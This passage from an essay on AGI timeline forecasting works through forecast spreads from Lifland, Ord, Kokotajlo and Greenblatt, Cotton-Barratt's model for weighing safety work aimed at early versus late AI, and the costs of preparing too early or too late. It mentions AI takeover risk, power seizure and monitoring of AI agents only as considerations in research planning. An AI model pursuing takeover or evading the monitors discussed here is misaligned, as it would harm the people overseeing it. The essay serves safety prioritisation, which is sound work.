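Doubling every wait adds the same amount to every logarithm, so s doesn't change. The chance of AGI within two years falls to the original forecast's chance within one year. If the forecaster also widens the range by raising s to 1.5, the median wait still doubles, but the chance of AGI within two years is only about one percentage point lower than in the original forecast.

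The wider range makes sense if the forecaster is unsure how large the delay factor is. Suppose the factor has a median of 2, its logarithm has a standard deviation of d, and it is independent of the original wait. The new s is then √(0.9² + d²). For s to reach 1.5, d must be 1.2, which gives about a two-thirds chance that the delay factor is between 0.6 and 6.6. If d is 0.5, the two-thirds range is 1.2 to 3.3, and the chance of AGI within two years is 6%. Few people should be confident enough to use the narrower range, since the scored AI forecasts had delay factors from below 0.1 to about 3.

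Adding three years to every possible waiting time rules out AGI within three years. This is unreasonable because it treats an average delay as a minimum. If there is a 50% chance of no delay and a 50% chance of a six-year delay, the average is also three years, but the chance of AGI within two years is still 8%. To put that chance at zero, a forecaster would have to be certain that every laboratory will be delayed.

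Doubling the median wait also has less effect on timelines that are already very short. With an s of 0.9, it cuts a 50% chance by any given date to 22%. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder was mid-2028, about two years away. Doubling that wait would still have left roughly a one-in-five chance of its arrival by mid-2028.

### How wide are real timelines?

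In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 forecasts, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. Ord's forecast for transformative AI, from a few months later, has a median of 2038 and a central 80% that runs from 3 to 100 years. Because 10% of a bell curve lies more than 1.28 standard deviations below its middle, the early half of each forecast gives

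s = ln(median ÷ 10th percentile) ÷ 1.28

The late half gives another estimate of s, using the 90th percentile and the median.

| | Lifland, Automated Coder | Ord, transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance within | 1.5 years | 3 years |
| 50% chance within | 6.5 years | 12 years |
| 90% chance within | 59 years | 100 years |
| s, early half | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| s, late half | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Implied chance within 2 years | 15% | 5% |

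The two forecasts have almost the same shape, but Ord's waiting times are about twice as long. The forecasts are for different events, and an Automated Coder would probably come before transformative AI. For Ord's forecast, the formula also gives a 21% chance of transformative AI within five years, close to his own figure of one in five.

Ord's and Lifland's forecasts are both wider on the late side, even on a logarithmic scale. Using Lifland's late-side s of 1.7 for the early side too would raise the chance of an Automated Coder within two years from 15% to 25%. Lifland's range was slightly wider than Ord's in proportion to the wait, since the 90th-percentile wait was 39 times the 10th in Lifland's forecast and 33 times in Ord's. One reader of *Broad timelines* nevertheless complained that Ord should have narrowed his uncertainty at least to something like Lifland's.

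Neither Lifland nor Kokotajlo ruled out early arrival, even when being cautious. Lifland added a year and a half to the model's median, but his caution mostly affected the late tail, moving the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept the median and widened both tails. He gave a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. Those figures imply an s of between 1.0 and 1.2, whether they refer to the Automated Coder or to AGI.

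### Ord's case for planning across the whole range

Ord argues in *Broad timelines* that most people should stop choosing between short and long timelines and plan for the whole range. He divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms, which gives a 28% chance of AGI in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. The next term is the most likely, but a government that prepared only for that term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

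He warns officials against two mistakes. One is to pick whichever plausible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear up, which probably won't happen until AGI is about to arrive.

Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to do more to prepare for early AI, because the world would be least ready for it. But he thinks people who already work on AI safety may have focused too much on early AI and neglected projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, so a one-in-five chance of transformative AI by then leaves it with 80% of the value it would otherwise have. For a project that takes ten years, the formula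 gives a 43% chance of being too late, which leaves 57% of the value.

These figures depend heavily on whose timeline the planner uses. Kokotajlo's median was about four years away when Ord wrote, so by Kokotajlo's forecast, a book that took five years to write was more likely than not to come too late. Ord also accepts that safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which favours quick projects. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for both the risk of coming too late and the greater neglect of safety work now.

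Long projects also have to suit a world that will have changed by the time they finish. Ord points out that by 2035, other companies might lead AI, China might make its own advanced chips, and widespread unemployment might have changed what voters will accept. Plans that rely on knowing the people now in charge would lose much of their value, and policies that are politically impossible today might become possible.

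### Greenblatt's reply

In a comment on the essay, Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, agreed with many of Ord's points but argued that most people should still focus on short timelines. He gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Those figures imply an s of about 1.0 and a 19% chance within two years.

He also thought that each person's work would make more difference if AGI came early. Fewer people would have worked on the problem by then, the danger would be greater, and safety measures are easier to design for systems like today's than for unknown future ones. People may also think more practically about a problem they expect to face soon.

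He also argued that work aimed at short timelines usually carries over well to longer ones, and that the reverse is less true. A method for monitoring today's AI agents, for example, might still be useful in ten years, but a training programme for teenagers won't help much if AGI arrives before they finish school. Another reader doubted that focusing on early AGI does so little harm if AGI is far away. This reader wrote that AI companies use the belief that AGI is coming soon to justify building it themselves, which advances AI capabilities. The objection applies more to companies than to independent safety researchers, who can prepare for early AGI without building it.

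### Weighing an early case against a late one

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a formula for comparing safety work aimed at AI that comes early with work aimed at AI that comes late:

value of early work ÷ value of late work = (early probability ÷ late probability) × (early relevance ÷ late relevance) × (late effort ÷ early effort)

Relevance means how useful today's work would be in each case. Effort means all the work done on the problem before AI arrives. Effort matters because nobody knows how hard the problem is. If solving it might take anywhere from a hundred to a hundred thousand researcher-years, each doubling of effort should add about the same chance of success, so one more researcher-year is worth about half as much when the total effort is twice as large.

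Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, counting AI within 20 years as early and AI 20 to 70 years away as late. By the median estimates, early AI was only 0.22 times as likely as late AI, but multiplying by the other two factors, 1.5 and 10, made work on early AI about 3.3 times as valuable. The estimates varied widely. Answers for the effort ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30, and no more than eight people answered any question.

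A second version of the model assumed that work done today attracts more people to the problem, whose work attracts still more. This favours the late case, which leaves more time for growth, so the ratio fell to 0.66. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth probably lay between the two versions.

Neither version allows for projects that finish too late. The following invented example does, and it uses the original forecast's 15% chance of AGI within two years. An organisation has 200 researcher-years to spend, and each doubling of total effort adds 10 percentage points to the chance of making AGI safe.

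| | AGI within two years | AGI later |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 15% | 85% |
| Researcher-years from everyone else before AGI | 2,000 | 30,000 |
| Gain in the chance of success from 200 more | 1.4 points | 0.10 points |
| Chance of finishing the work in time | 60% | 100% |
| Overall gain | 0.12 points | 0.08 points |

The early case is less than a fifth as likely as the late one, but the organisation should still spend its researcher-years on it. Before diminishing returns, the early work is worth (0.15 ÷ 0.85) × (30,000 ÷ 2,000) × 0.6, or about 1.6, times as much as the late work. That advantage would disappear once the early case had received roughly 1,200 extra researcher-years, so the example doesn't justify moving every researcher to it.

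The conclusion reverses if any one of these is true:

- The chance of AGI within two years is below 10%.
- The late case will receive less than about nine times as much effort as the early one.
- The early work has less than a 38% chance of finishing in time.
- Each researcher-year spent on training and recruitment now produces more than about one and a half researcher-years for the late case.

Doubling the median and widening the range leaves a 14% chance of AGI within two years, which is above the 10% threshold and still favors preparing for early AGI. Doubling every waiting time instead leaves a 4% chance, which is well below the threshold and favors preparing for later AGI. Two forecasters who agree on a ten-year median could therefore reasonably assign the same staff to opposite projects if their forecasts differ in spread.

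Greenblatt's argument about carry-over can justify the early work even at 4%, because work aimed at the early case may still have some value if AGI doesn't come within two years. In the example, it beats work aimed at the late case if it would then be worth more than about two-thirds as much as the late work. That standard is hard to meet for an emergency plan written around one company's current models, but perhaps easy for general research on detecting deception.

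### Who should prepare for which case?

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, adds to the comparison how good the future would be if people prevented an AI takeover. It considers cases in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It gives two estimates of how much more the future would be worth in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, 29% and 54%, mainly because very fast progress makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Preventing a takeover in the 2027 case would then be the better goal only for someone who could reduce the risk by that much more than in the 2035 case. The same correction would lower the early advantage in the worked example from 1.6 to 1.2 or 1.0.

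The paper acknowledges that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have produced the opposite ranking. Its numbers aren't reliable enough to decide where to work, but they show that a modest early advantage can disappear once the comparison includes what happens after a disaster is avoided.

Forethought gives different advice to people with different resources. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably focus on early AGI, when skilled people would be scarcer than money. Funders should focus more on AGI arriving around 2035, because tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well before the end of 2027. More time would let them build organisations and perhaps pay for large numbers of AI systems that do research under human control. People trying to improve the long-run future, rather than prevent a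 takeover, should look ten or more years ahead.

Detailed plans based on existing safety techniques are most useful if AGI comes soon, while reaching out to students, supporting junior politicians and building a safety community in China all take years to have an effect. A large funder can support both kinds of project, but most individuals can do only one or two things at once and should give more weight to what they do unusually well.

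### The cost of preparing too late or too soon

If AGI comes before governments have prepared, they may have time only for blunt emergency measures. Preparation is worth buying if the chance that it will be needed is greater than its cost divided by the harm it would prevent. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of harm if AGI came within two years, but would be useless otherwise. It is worth buying if the chance of AGI within two years is above 5%. The chance is that high in the original and widened forecasts, but not in the one with every wait doubled. If the measure would prevent $100 billion of harm, the threshold falls to 1%, and the chance is above that in all three forecasts. A government therefore doesn't need to know whether the planning fallacy applies to AGI before buying cheap protection against very large losses.

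Preparing too soon also has drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable. A rule written for today's models could also use up political support that a better rule would need later. Rules that expire unless legislators renew them would reduce that risk.

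Funders who spend money on the wrong methods have less left when researchers find better ones, but they can also lose money they save. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* concluded that funders should probably increase their spending immediately. It named the FTX Foundation among the philanthropic organisations with a crucial role in funding the work. The foundation collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022, so any money it had saved for later was lost.

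The risk to credibility is harder to plan for. Ord observes that most people treat a named year as the point when they may start complaining that nothing has happened, and he expected this to happen to *AI 2027*. It began a year early, and in January 2026 the AI Futures Project protested that several news articles had wrongly implied it was confident of a milestone in 2027. It also added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the scenario's foreword. Cotton-Barratt warned in 2015 that if safety work seemed confident that AI was coming soon, it could look silly when AI didn't arrive, which would make it harder to get attention for the likelier case that AI arrives late.

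A well-calibrated forecaster can't avoid this entirely. Someone who warns of a 15% chance of AGI within two years will usually see those two years pass without it. Forecasters can help by giving the chances for several dates from the start, such as 15% within two years, 50% within five and 78% within ten. On that forecast, if two years pass without AGI and nothing else has changed, the chance that it arrives in the following two years is 29%, almost double the original 15%. Two years without AGI would therefore be a poor reason to stop preparing.
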